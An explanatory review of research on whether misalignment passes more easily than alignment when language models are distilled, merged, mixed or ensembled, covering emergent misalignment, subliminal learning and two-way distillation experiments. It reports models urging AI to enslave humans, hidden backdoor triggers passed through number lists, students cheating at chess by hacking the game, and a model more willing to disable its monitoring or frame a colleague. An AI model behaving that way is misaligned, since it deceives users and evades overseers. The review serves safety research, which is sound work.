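# Does misalignment spread more easily than alignment when AI models are combined?

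## What it means for one trait to spread more easily than another

Developers seldom build an AI language model from scratch. They train new models on the answers of older ones, mix training data from several sources, average the weights of separate models, pool the outputs of multiple models, and have models work together as agents. Each of these practices combines parts that may differ in how safe they are, so it matters which part the result resembles. If unsafe traits spread more easily than safe ones, one unsafe component could make the whole system unsafe, but otherwise a safe component might correct an unsafe one.

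A model is misaligned if it gives harmful, deceptive or malicious answers on the test a study uses, and aligned if it seldom or never does. The misalignment rate is the percentage of sampled answers that the study's judge, usually another language model, marks as misaligned. The parents of a combination are the models, or the model and data source, that go into it.

### How developers train a language model

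A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (its weights) that together predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides model development into stages. In pretraining, the developer runs the network over an enormous body of text for weeks or months and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but doesn't reliably answer helpfully or decline dangerous requests. Developers instil these behaviours in post-training. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, often a collection of example answers to imitate. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests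 and behave well.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes in full how the Allen Institute for AI trained a family of models. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The first round of fine-tuning for the smaller reasoning model used about 2.27 million prompts, of which roughly 4% concerned safety.

### Five ways to combine models

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions cases in which 1,000 examples from a leading model were enough to produce a highly capable student. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) compares three forms of distillation. In the first, the student trains on answers that the teacher wrote. In the second, the student matches the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next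 token in those answers, which gives it much more information. In the third, the student writes the answers itself, and the teacher supplies only the probability of each token the student chose. A student can acquire a teacher's trait even from data that show no sign of the trait, an effect called subliminal learning.

Data mixing happens earlier, when the developer blends training examples from several sources or trains on one source after another. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conditional misalignment* that bad examples can enter the mix by accident or through deliberate poisoning, and that benign data then dilute them. The natural parents for comparison are the models that each source would produce alone.

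Weight averaging is the simplest kind of model merging. It combines two networks of the same shape by setting each merged weight to (1 − α) times the weight in one parent plus α times the matching weight in the other. It requires no further training, and the merged model takes the same compute to run as either parent. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that averaging works well only between related networks. Two networks that started from different random weights may hold the same feature in different places, so averaging them combines unrelated parts. Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model share a layout and usually stay close enough for the average to work.

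An ensemble keeps the models' weights separate and combines their outputs when they are used. The survey *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (2025) groups the methods by when they act: a router can pick a suitable model before any model answers, the models can combine their predictions while generating an answer, or a final step can work on finished answers. Combining predictions during generation commonly means averaging the models' next-token probabilities and sampling from the average, the procedure that *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (2026) describes.

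An agent is a model that software equips with tools, such as a browser or a memory file, so that it can pursue a goal over many steps. In multi-agent work, several agents share a job, and each reads messages, code and notes that the others wrote. Any influence they have on one another passes through this text, so nobody needs to change their weights.

These practices are routine, and developers can use several of them together. Ettinger and colleagues used three of the five in one recipe. They mixed data from many sources, took fine-tuning answers from two outside models (QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1), and made their final fine-tuned reasoning model by merging two versions trained at different learning rates.

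### Emergent misalignment

Experiments on this subject need a misaligned parent model, and many create one using an effect that Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws, and the model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code. According to a press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), it gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, against 0% for the original model. In one answer, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. Such broad misbehaviour after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples is called emergent misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, apply the term only if the fine-tuning caused the change, both the prompt and the bad content lie outside the subject of the training data,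 and the change is not merely a loss of ability. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, but not with correct advice on those subjects. The apparent purpose of the bad examples also matters. When the users in the training data asked for insecure code for educational purposes, the original study found no broad misbehaviour, although Dubiński and colleagues later found conditional misalignment, which appears only when a prompt resembles the bad training data.

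The method is convenient for studying combinations because it produces two models with the same architecture and pretraining that differ in little except a short period of fine-tuning and the behaviour that resulted.

### Three versions of the claim

Roughly, the claim is that when someone combines an aligned model with a misaligned one, misalignment carries over more easily than alignment. "More easily" can mean at least three things, and an experiment may support one of them without testing the others.

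1. The dose claim: a small misaligned share has a large effect.
2. The position claim: the combination lies nearer to its misaligned parent than to its aligned one.
3. The direction claim: misalignment moves an aligned model further than alignment moves a misaligned one, under the same conditions.

Only the direction claim compares misalignment's effect on an aligned model with alignment's effect on a misaligned one. Suppose that a training set with 5% bad examples raises an aligned model's misalignment rate from 0% to 10%. The dose claim holds. But if 5% good examples would have lowered a misaligned model's rate from 20% to 3%, alignment is the more potent of the two, and an experimenter who tested only the bad examples would not know. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and, with 200 benign examples, removed the misalignment as far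 as their test could detect. Small doses can have large effects in either direction, so a finding about one direction may only show that fine-tuned models are easy to change.

### Position between the parents

To compare experiments at all, one needs a scale that does not depend on the particular test. Studies of emergent misalignment differ a good deal here. Dubiński and colleagues build their main test on eight open-ended questions, Wang and colleagues use 44 prompts and a stricter judge, and Domingues and colleagues use 3,202 items that cover eight kinds of misbehaviour. A rate of 20% on one of these tests has no fixed equivalent on another. What can travel between them is where a combination falls relative to its own parents:

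position = (combined score − misaligned parent's score) ÷ (aligned parent's score − misaligned parent's score)

A value of 0 means the combination matches the misaligned parent, and 1 means it matches the aligned one. In an invented example, the aligned parent has a misalignment rate of 2%, the misaligned parent 42%, and their combination 12%. The position is (12 − 42) ÷ (2 − 42) = 0.75, so the combination lies three quarters of the way from the misaligned parent to the aligned one. A test that doubled every rate would give the same 0.75.

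Dividing by the gap also helps avoid mistaking a high starting score for extra vulnerability. A model with a high score has further to fall, so it can lose more raw points without being more vulnerable. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that, when researchers fine-tuned many models on insecure code, those that began better aligned lost more alignment (a correlation of −0.60 between initial alignment and the change). The scale is less reliable when the parents have similar scores. If they differ by only two percentage points, one point of sampling noise in the combined model's score shifts its position by half the scale.

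The neutral score is 0.5 only when the parents have equal weight. If a misaligned parent contributes a share w, a mixture that reflects both parents proportionally scores 1 − w. With 20% bad data, for example, the neutral score is 0.8, so a score of 0.6 shows a disproportionate effect from misalignment even though it is closer to the aligned parent's score. This baseline is exact for an ensemble that averages probabilities and gives a one-token answer, because its chance of a bad answer is the weighted average of its members' chances. For merged weights, the baseline is only a convention, because networks are not linear and a model halfway between two sets of weights may not behave halfway between the two parents.

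Ordinary skills can spread very unevenly when models are combined. In *FusionEval*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained five specialists from one small base model, Qwen3-4B, and merged them by several methods. On a test of calling external software, the tool-use specialist scored 66.0 and the other specialists just under 30. A plain average of all five scored 33.8, about 0.11 of the way from the other specialists' score to the tool-use specialist's, where equal shares would predict 0.2. Most of the more complex merging methods did worse, at around 31. Yet the same plain average kept nearly all of the science specialist's score on a test of graduate-level questions (51.3 against 51.9), and one form of distillation preserved tool use entirely. So a merge can lose most of a trait that is neither good nor bad, and how easily a trait spreads depends on the method of combination as well as on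 the trait.

### Why the test has to run both ways

Distillation has no equal-weight setting. The student usually starts as a copy of the aligned parent, at position 1, and moves towards the misaligned teacher, at 0. Its final position depends on the amount of training, the learning rate and the data. It might be at 0.9 if training stops early and at 0.3 if training continues. Because the experimenter could get either figure by changing the number of steps, neither is evidence about whether misalignment spreads more easily than alignment.

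The remedy is to add a reverse run, which starts from the misaligned model, gives it the aligned teacher, holds everything else fixed, and measures how far it moves from 0. Suppose the aligned student moves 0.6, from 1 to 0.4, and the misaligned student moves 0.7, from 0 to 0.7. Alignment has then moved its student further, even though the forward run alone would show a good model losing more than half of its good behaviour. An experiment that measures both movements under the same conditions is a two-way test, and only such a test provides evidence about the direction claim. With an equal-weight average of weights or probabilities, a single combination covers both runs, because merging A into B gives the same result as merging B into A. In that case, the position claim and the direction claim are equivalent.

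Testing both directions under the same conditions is hard. Askin and colleagues distilled in both directions, but when the teacher wrote the training answers, they filtered out the misaligned teacher's visibly misaligned answers and left the aligned teacher's answers unfiltered, which puts misalignment at a disadvantage. A subtler problem in almost every experiment of this type is that the misaligned parent is normally an aligned model that has had some bad fine-tuning, so the reverse run returns it to a recent state. A quick recovery may then reflect the order of training more than any advantage of alignment. A fully balanced design would include a model that had a long period of bad training followed by a brief period of good training.

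### The scoring effect

Even a perfectly even mixture can look like a victory for misalignment if the standard of success is lopsided. People often ask of a safe system that it never do a certain thing. If one bad answer counts as failure, and answers go wrong independently with probability p, then the chance of failure over n answers is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Suppose an aligned parent has a misalignment rate of 0%, a misaligned parent has a rate of 2%, and their combination has a rate of 1%. Measured by rates, the combination's position is 0.5. Measured by the chance of at least one failure in 100 answers, the parents are at 0% and 87% and the combination is at 63%, so its position is 0.27. The distortion is larger when the misaligned parent is worse. A model that misbehaves in 20% of its answers must lose more than 96% of that misbehaviour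 to have an even chance of giving 100 answers without a failure.

Safety therefore looks easier to lose than to gain because of how answers are counted. If the rule were reversed, so that one good answer was enough to pass, alignment would seem to spread more easily. The formula also assumes that answers are independent. If bad answers are concentrated in a few conversations, a given conversation is less likely to contain one. The counting rule doesn't affect studies that report plain rates, as Dubiński and colleagues do from 100 sampled answers per question. It matters when someone uses those rates to judge whether a system is safe to use. A low tolerance for failure may be quite reasonable in that judgment, but it reflects the stakes rather than how easily misalignment spreads.

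A judge's cut-off can distort the result in the other direction. In a common scheme, which Domingues and colleagues follow, the judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and only answers below 30 count as misaligned. Suppose one parent always scored 0, the other always scored 100, and the merged model always scored 50. The merged model's misalignment rate would be 0% and its position 1, as though the misaligned parent had no effect on it.

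## Training a student on a misaligned teacher's harmless-looking data

A developer who trains a student on a teacher's answers can first read them and remove the bad ones. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that the student may still pick up the teacher's traits. Their paper, published in *Nature* in 2026, named this effect subliminal learning.

### The number experiment

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes the procedure. Experimenters give the teacher a trait, collect its answers to unrelated prompts, fine-tune the student on those prompts and answers, and then ask the student about the subject of the trait. The trait usually comes from a system prompt, an instruction that precedes every conversation and might tell the teacher that it loves cats. Cloud and colleagues also used teachers that acquired their trait through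 fine-tuning.

In the best-known version, the teacher continues lists of random numbers. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated this with three-digit numbers in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, kept 10,000 examples, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on them without the system prompt. They then asked the student 50 questions, such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each.

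In the original experiment, students trained on an owl-loving teacher's numbers chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline, according to Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*. Teachers also passed on traits through computer code and written-out mathematical reasoning. Cloud and colleagues then trained students on number sequences from a teacher that fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned. The students became misaligned too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

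Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but in the open model Qwen2.5-7B they found it for only four animals (cat, penguin, panda and phoenix), as Nief and colleagues note. Cloud's team also considered its chosen traits simplistic and called for work on more complex ones, according to Nature Asia's press summary.

### Numbers from a malicious teacher

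In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) used a system prompt to make a teacher malicious, had it write number sequences, and fine-tuned the same base model on them. They used a classifier to measure the share of valid free-form answers that were misaligned. That share rose from 0.0% to 29.5% for Qwen2.5-7B but reached only 0.6% for Llama-3.1-8B.

A second experiment paired each of three teachers with each of three students. Each teacher wrote 40,000 sequences. In each pairing, the student trained on the 10,000 of its teacher's sequences that best fitted the malicious prompt according to the student's own probabilities. The table gives the students' misalignment rates.

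| Teacher that wrote the numbers | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 45.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Llama | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Gemma | 0.0% | 0.8% | 8.2% |

The first column also works as a control for fine-tuning itself, which can weaken a model's safety training whatever the data contain. The Qwen student stayed at or below 0.4% when its 10,000 lists of numbers came from a malicious Llama or Gemma. The misalignment it picked up from a malicious copy of itself therefore came from something that only that copy had put in the numbers.

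Ordinary text can transmit more misalignment than number lists. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unpopular aesthetic preferences, which produced emergent misalignment, and then asked it questions about itself. A fresh GPT-4.1 trained on these self-descriptions became slightly more misaligned than its teacher, which puts its position a little below 0. Self-descriptions from the normal GPT-4.1 had no similar effect. The student was more misaligned than its teacher in scenarios where it could disable its monitoring or frame a colleague, but less misaligned in its answers to plain questions. A model's description of its own character is related to whether it is misaligned, so this is a looser case of subliminal learning than the number lists.

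### The shared-starting-point theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, state it in words: if teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough step of gradient descent on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the data are about. (Gradient descent is the standard training method, which repeatedly nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error.)

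The core of the argument is short. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + d the teacher's weights once it has its trait. If d is small, it changes the model's output on an input x by about J(x)d, where J(x) is the matrix that records how sensitive each output is to each weight. Suppose the student minimises half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. With learning rate η, and with E for the average over the training inputs, the student's first step is

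s = η E[J(x)ᵀJ(x)] d

and the overlap between that step and the teacher's displacement is

d · s = η E[‖J(x)d‖²] ≥ 0

An average of squares cannot be negative, so the student never steps away from the teacher. It steps towards the teacher whenever the teacher's change affects the outputs, even if the outputs are numbers and the change concerns owls. If the teacher got its trait from a small gradient step on some loss L, then d points along −∇L, so the student's step also reduces L, even though the student has seen no examples of the teacher's task.

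This approximation does not depend on whether the trait is good or bad. The step s is proportional to d, so reversing d reverses the step without changing its length. Let d be the difference between an aligned model and a misaligned one. If the two models are close enough to have nearly the same J, an aligned student trained on the misaligned teacher's data and a misaligned student trained on the aligned teacher's data take first steps of equal length in opposite directions. If misalignment does spread more easily through distillation, the cause must be something the approximation leaves out, such as a large gap between the models, the effect of many steps, or the way a change in weights becomes a change in behaviour.

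The theorem gives the direction of the student's first step but no minimum size. It also concerns only weights, and a student whose weights have moved slightly towards its teacher's may behave just as before. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), which studies a quantum version of the effect, describes the proof as a local statement. It does not guarantee that later steps keep moving the student towards the teacher once the teacher has moved far from the shared starting model. Moving the teacher further makes it easier to tell apart from the starting model, but can reduce the fraction of that movement that the student recovers.

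*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) formally describes a toy version of the experiment, which can be used to study what happens over many training steps. A small network has ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and a few spare outputs that mean nothing. The teacher learns the digits, while the student learns only to copy the teacher's spare outputs on images of pure noise. Kitkana and Arora (2026) ran this 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, and the students recognised 55.3% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. The step that improved copying also improved digit recognition 78% of the time, but only slightly. The mean cosine between the two gradients was 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared component from each step, the student copied the spare outputs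 as well as before but its accuracy on digits fell to 10.1%, so a very small alignment sustained over many steps was enough to improve digit recognition.

The cleanest evidence for the mechanism is this demonstration, in which a useful trait, the ability to read digits, passes through meaningless data.

Liu and colleagues found the same slow accumulation in language models. They scored each number sequence by how much more probable the malicious prompt made it than neutral prompts did. For text written under the malicious prompt, the average score equals a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so it cannot be negative. This also holds for any other prompt, kind or malicious. In Qwen, a sequence's score correlated at only 0.18 with the effect of one training step on that sequence. But when they sorted the sequences into ten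 groups by score and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average score and its student's total movement was 0.85.

### What the student learns from the numbers

The theorem explains why a student should move towards its teacher, but not how a list of numbers can convey a liking for cats in particular. One possible answer involves steering vectors, which are fixed directions that shift a model's behaviour, for instance towards talking about cats, when added to its activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text). In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that the trait prompt acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, that this leaves slight traces even in number lists, and that the student reproduces those traces by learning nearly the same vector.

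They measured the teacher's vector as the average difference between its activations with the trait prompt and with a neutral one, and the student's as the average difference that fine-tuning made. The two grew steadily more similar during training, while a student that trained on a neutral teacher's numbers showed little similarity. They then intervened at both ends:

- Removing the vector from the prompted teacher while it wrote its numbers eliminated nearly all of the transfer.
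- Adding the vector to an unprompted teacher was enough to produce transfer.
- Removing the learned vector from a trained student took away more than half of its new preference.

This account predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, the preference that a vector could induce directly correlated at 0.75 with the preference that students acquired from the numbers, and preferences for animals whose vectors had no direct effect did not transfer. Students also picked up random vectors, but their behaviour did not visibly change. On this view, how likely a trait is to transfer depends on how strongly its direction affects the model, so harmful traits would transfer more easily only if their directions had stronger effects. Blank and colleagues did not compare harmful directions with benevolent ones.

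A second line of work tries to locate the signal in the data. At most positions in a number list, a cat-loving copy of the model and an owl-loving one would write the same next token. Simon Schrodi and colleagues used the term "divergence tokens" for the few places where the copies would differ. Nief and colleagues report that, in the Schrodi experiments, leaving these tokens out of the student's training eliminated the effect. The same work undercut an earlier theory that particular numbers are linked to particular animals, because transfer continued without the linked numbers. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) compared filters and found that divergence tokens were the best target for most animals and models. But finding them requires versions of the teacher with other traits, so the method is of limited use against an unknown trait. This account is compatible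 with the first, which describes what the student does with the signal rather than where it is.

### How fragile the effect is

Most experiments on open models train the student with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction. The correction is the product of two thin matrices whose width is called the rank. Nief and colleagues found that transfer first strengthens and then weakens as the rank grows. The best rank was 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and transfer vanished when they trained all the weights. They conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer with full fine-tuning, and found that transfer required an adaptive optimiser, a training rule that sets a separate step size for each weight. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) disputes the need for an adaptive optimiser when a steering vector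 biases the teacher directly. It also cites work by Feng that found transfer at every LoRA rank once the learning rate and the amount of data suited that rank.

The test prompt also affects how often the trait appears. In one of Nief and colleagues' runs, the student trained under a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, it mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals. The figure was 13.0% with an empty prompt and 0.9% with Qwen's default prompt. As with conditional misalignment, an auditor who used a different prompt from the one in training could miss the trait.

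Data can carry a teacher's trait even when a student trained on them doesn't seem to pick it up. Hu and colleagues searched for the system prompt that would best explain a set of number lists. In theory, if the dataset is large enough, that prompt is the one the teacher had. In 18 of 20 attempts, the search produced a prompt that named the right animal. The search also worked on datasets from which the student had learned nothing. Some students that had seemed unable to learn the trait did acquire it when the team changed which of their weights could be updated in training.

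Changing the rank, optimiser or prompt can take the transfer of the same trait from almost none to almost complete, so the size of the effect in any one experiment is hard to interpret. A comparison of good and bad traits would have to hold all these settings fixed, and perhaps also tune them separately for each trait.

### Paraphrases and different base models

Models are rarely trained on number lists, so Gisler and colleagues tested paraphrases of ordinary sentences instead. They prompted GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal and had it write the paraphrases, and a second model rejected any that changed the meaning. A student trained on the dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases chose dolphins 19 points more often than a student trained on a neutral teacher's. The increase was 11 points for eagles and about 2 points each for elephants and wolves, and owls showed no significant change.

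The team then had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase sentences that insulted dolphins. The student's liking for dolphins still rose by 18 points. When a neutral teacher paraphrased the same insults, they did not make the student like dolphins any less. The plain meaning of the text had almost no effect in this set-up, so the result doesn't show that a writer's hidden bias overpowers it.

The wording has to come from the biased teacher. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes earlier findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing a finished dataset destroys the signal. It compares the teacher to a random network, in which only a model with the same internal layout can trace tiny differences in output back to the right cause.

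That would explain why transfer between different base models is weak. Cloud and colleagues saw none from GPT-4.1 to Qwen, and every off-diagonal entry in the table above is below 1%. Blank and colleagues attribute this to different models representing the same concept by different directions, so the traces that one model's vector leaves in a number list have little effect on another model.

Traits can also pass between different base models when the data have more content. Hu and colleagues mention a study by Andrew Draganov and colleagues that found such transfer with a broad range of prompts, although Gisler and colleagues point out that hints of the trait remained in that text after filtering. Hu and colleagues instead took a real dataset of human-style preferences and kept the examples that agreed best with a prompt for sycophancy or misalignment. Training on this selection produced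 the trait in other base models too, even though no biased model had written the data. For a developer, then, transfer through data with no hint of the trait is mainly a risk when teacher and student come from the same base model, as when a company trains its next version on the last one's output.

### Backdoors, skills and cheating

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a teacher can pass on traits more complicated than a preference for owls, which a prompt can easily produce. One was a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. The teacher answered in French when a prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. Students trained only on its numbers answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and for none of the others. The researchers also steered a teacher to cheat at chess by hacking the game. Students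 trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers.

Another experiment tested a harmless skill, counting the letters in a string of words. The teacher answered ordinary instructions, and anything about spelling or counting was filtered out. Training on these answers raised the student's accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% when LoRA adapted only the attention layers (the parts of the network that relate words to one another) in both teacher and student. A control student trained on data from the original model scored 26.6%.

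We put these results on the common scale by treating the original model as the aligned parent and the teacher as the misaligned parent, so 1 means no transfer and 0 means complete transfer. We assume the original model answers in French 0% of the time.

| Trait | Original model | Teacher | Student | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French after a female name | 0% | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0.75 |
| Attempts to cheat at chess | 10.9% | nearly 100% | 58.3% | about 0.47 |
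| Letter counting, all layers | 27.3% | 97.6% | 44.1% | 0.76 |
| Letter counting, attention layers only | 27.3% | 95.2% | 59.8% | 0.52 |

The students in the cheating and counting experiments changed by similar amounts. The models, data and length of training differed, so the comparison doesn't measure which behavior spreads more easily. But it gives no sign that a harmful tendency has an advantage over a useful skill.

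Some of these traits needed a stronger signal than plain text. In the chess runs and the main backdoor runs, the student matched the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens. When the student saw only the tokens the teacher wrote, the backdoor still transferred, but with 50 times as much data and at a peak of 17.0%. The skill results also suggest that a single steering vector may explain a taste for cats but be too simple to explain a learned ability. The best vector that Dubiński and colleagues could find raised letter-counting accuracy to 48.8%, compared with 59.8% for the better student. For counts above those in the teacher's training, the vector gave no correct answers, while that student got 11.1% right.

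### A trait in a judge's scores

In all the experiments so far, the student imitates something the teacher wrote or chose, but in reinforcement learning it may never see the other model's words. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small students write invented words or numbers, with eight attempts per prompt. A judge model scored each attempt by the probability it assigned to the text, and training made the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The judge was the student's own base model with a preference for some animal, and they compared each run with a matching run whose judge preferred a different animal.

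They tried 48 combinations of student, judge, type of text and pair of animals. Two failed a validity check, and in 17 the student's preference moved detectably towards its judge's. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7% between the runs, and few changed which animal the student named. No combination showed detectable transfer with larger judges or with judges from another model family.

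They then repeated the experiment with judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and paired each with a judge that favored polite, gentle or neutral ones. By the end of training, six of twelve combinations showed a detectable effect, but in two of those the student had moved away from its judge's preference. The students' implied choices shifted toward their judge's preference by at most one percentage point.

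This design comes close to testing whether misalignment spreads more easily than alignment, because it has both a bad judge and a good one. But Kim and Choi report half the difference between the two runs. A result of 2 could mean that the rude judge moved the student by 2 towards rudeness and the polite judge moved it by 2 towards politeness, or that the shifts were 3 and 1. Separate figures for the two runs wouldn't be enough either, because training also shifts the student for reasons unrelated to the judge's preference. Showing which judge had the larger effect would require a third run with a neutral judge.

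### The missing reverse experiment

Nearly all of these studies give a normal model an arbitrary or harmful trait. Their control students train on data from a normal teacher and stay normal. This supports the method but doesn't show whether alignment spreads, because a normal student already behaves like its normal teacher. In that case, d is zero in the theorem, and a misalignment rate that starts at 0% cannot fall.

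The reverse run would start with a misaligned student, such as the Qwen model that Liu and colleagues moved to 29.5%, and train it on number lists from the normal Qwen. The theorem predicts a first step back towards normal. But many kinds of harmless fine-tuning repair a misaligned model, as Wang and colleagues' 200 benign examples did, so a drop in misalignment alone would not confirm the prediction. The experiment would also need a second misaligned student, trained on equally innocent numbers from a normal Llama or Gemma. Only the difference between the two students would measure how much alignment had passed subliminally, and this could then be compared with the movement in the opposite direction.

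## Distillation tested in both directions

Askin and colleagues come closest to the missing reverse experiment, although their students learned from ordinary questions and answers instead of number lists. They used three open models that already had safety training, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-7B. To make a misaligned teacher, they fine-tuned one of these models on 4,100 bad answers of one kind, such as medical advice or summaries of financial texts. The 12 kinds covered three subjects and four tasks. The student started as a fresh copy of the original model, and the distillation prompts were 240 harmless requests on 29 topics.

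Each model was tested on new prompts of the same 12 kinds, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment, the common cut-off, and above 50 for coherence. Refusals did not count either way.

### Three loss functions

Training adjusts the student's weights to lower a number called the loss, so the choice of loss determines what the student can learn from its teacher. In the formulas below, xᵢ is the token at position i in an answer, and p(v) and q(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher, respectively, give to token v at that position.

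In plain imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, the teacher writes the answer and the loss is

−Σᵢ log p(xᵢ)

The loss falls as the student gives more probability to the tokens the teacher sampled. The student learns nothing about the other tokens the teacher was likely to sample.

In full-distribution matching, the teacher still writes the answer, but the student has to match its probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every place:

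Σᵢ Σᵥ q(v) log [q(v) ÷ p(v)]

Suppose the teacher would continue "You should" with "ask" 70% of the time and "stop" 30% of the time. Imitation trains the student on one of the two words, while this loss trains it on both percentages. The student can therefore learn a teacher's leaning towards bad advice even if every answer in the dataset is good.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher only scores it. The loss, averaged over the student's own answers, is

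Σᵢ [log p(xᵢ) − log q(xᵢ)]

If the student gave one of its tokens a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.2, the term is log 3, or about 1.1, and it pushes the student to use that token less. If the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student did, the term is negative and pushes the student to use it more. The student never trains on text the teacher wrote, and the teacher can adjust only what the student already tends to write.

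### From a misaligned teacher to an aligned student

Askin and colleagues give detailed results for Llama on four kinds of prompt (advice and critiques, in medicine and sport). The original model had a misalignment rate of 6.7%, and the misaligned teachers averaged 83.3%. The table gives the students' misalignment rates and their positions between the original model and the misaligned teacher, where 0 matches the teacher. In the last two columns, 7,500 maths problems replace the 240 open-ended prompts.

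| Form of distillation | Rate, open-ended prompts | Position | Rate, maths problems | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 57.6% | 0.34 | 25.6% | 0.75 |
| On-policy | 67.2% | 0.21 | 24.5% | 0.77 |
| Full distribution | 71.5% | 0.15 | 31.8% | 0.67 |

With open-ended prompts, all three students ended much closer to the misaligned teacher, even though a filter had removed the teacher's visibly bad answers. The on-policy student's result is the most surprising, because it trained only on its own text.

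A distilled student's position normally depends on when training stops, but these students had mostly stopped changing. Their misalignment rate stopped rising noticeably by the second pass through the data under imitation and full-distribution matching, and levelled off after the third under on-policy distillation. On the full set of 12 kinds, the Llama teachers' misalignment rate averaged 52.1%, and their students' averaged 29.8% with imitation, 41.2% with on-policy distillation and 39.9% with full-distribution matching. If the original model's rate on that set is also about 6.7%, the students' positions are 0.49, 0.24 and 0.27. Qwen and OLMo gave similar results.

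### From an aligned teacher to a misaligned student

In the reverse run, the misaligned teachers became the students, and the original model became the teacher. The prompts, learning rate and number of passes were the same as in the Llama comparison above. With full-distribution matching, the average misalignment rate across advice and critiques in medicine and finance fell from 75.3% to 0.4% for the Llama students and from 70.1% to 0.6% for the Qwen students. The other two forms of distillation also brought the students' rates close to the original model's.

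The Llama students' position is 0.99 if the original model scores 0% on these prompts and 1.09 if it scores 6.7%, as it did on the slightly different set above. Either way, the aligned teacher moved its students by about 1 on the common scale, so they roughly matched or passed its level. The misaligned teacher moved its students by at most 0.85, and by 0.66 under imitation. Taken at face value, these results show alignment spreading more fully than misalignment, which contradicts the claim that misalignment spreads more easily.

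### Why the aligned teacher may have done better

Askin and colleagues filtered only the misaligned teacher's answers, so the two runs were not perfectly matched. This could account for much of the gap under imitation, where the student learns only from the teacher's text. It is a poor explanation for the gap under the other two forms. On-policy distillation has no teacher text to filter. When the team filtered out 15–20% of the student's own answers during training, the Llama students' misalignment rate was 39.6%, compared with 39.3% without the filter. Full-distribution matching transferred about as much misalignment when the original, aligned model wrote the text and the misaligned teacher supplied only the probabilities.

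One experiment addresses a second worry, that the students recovered only because almost any harmless fine-tuning can repair a misaligned model. It reused 800 of the bad examples that had made the students misaligned, and trained the students to match the aligned teacher's probabilities for that text. Imitating the text itself would have reinforced the misalignment. Matching the teacher's probabilities instead reduced misalignment from 75.3% to 3.3% in the Llama students and from 70.1% to 0.4% in the Qwen students. Because the text was harmful, the repair has to have come from the teacher's probabilities.

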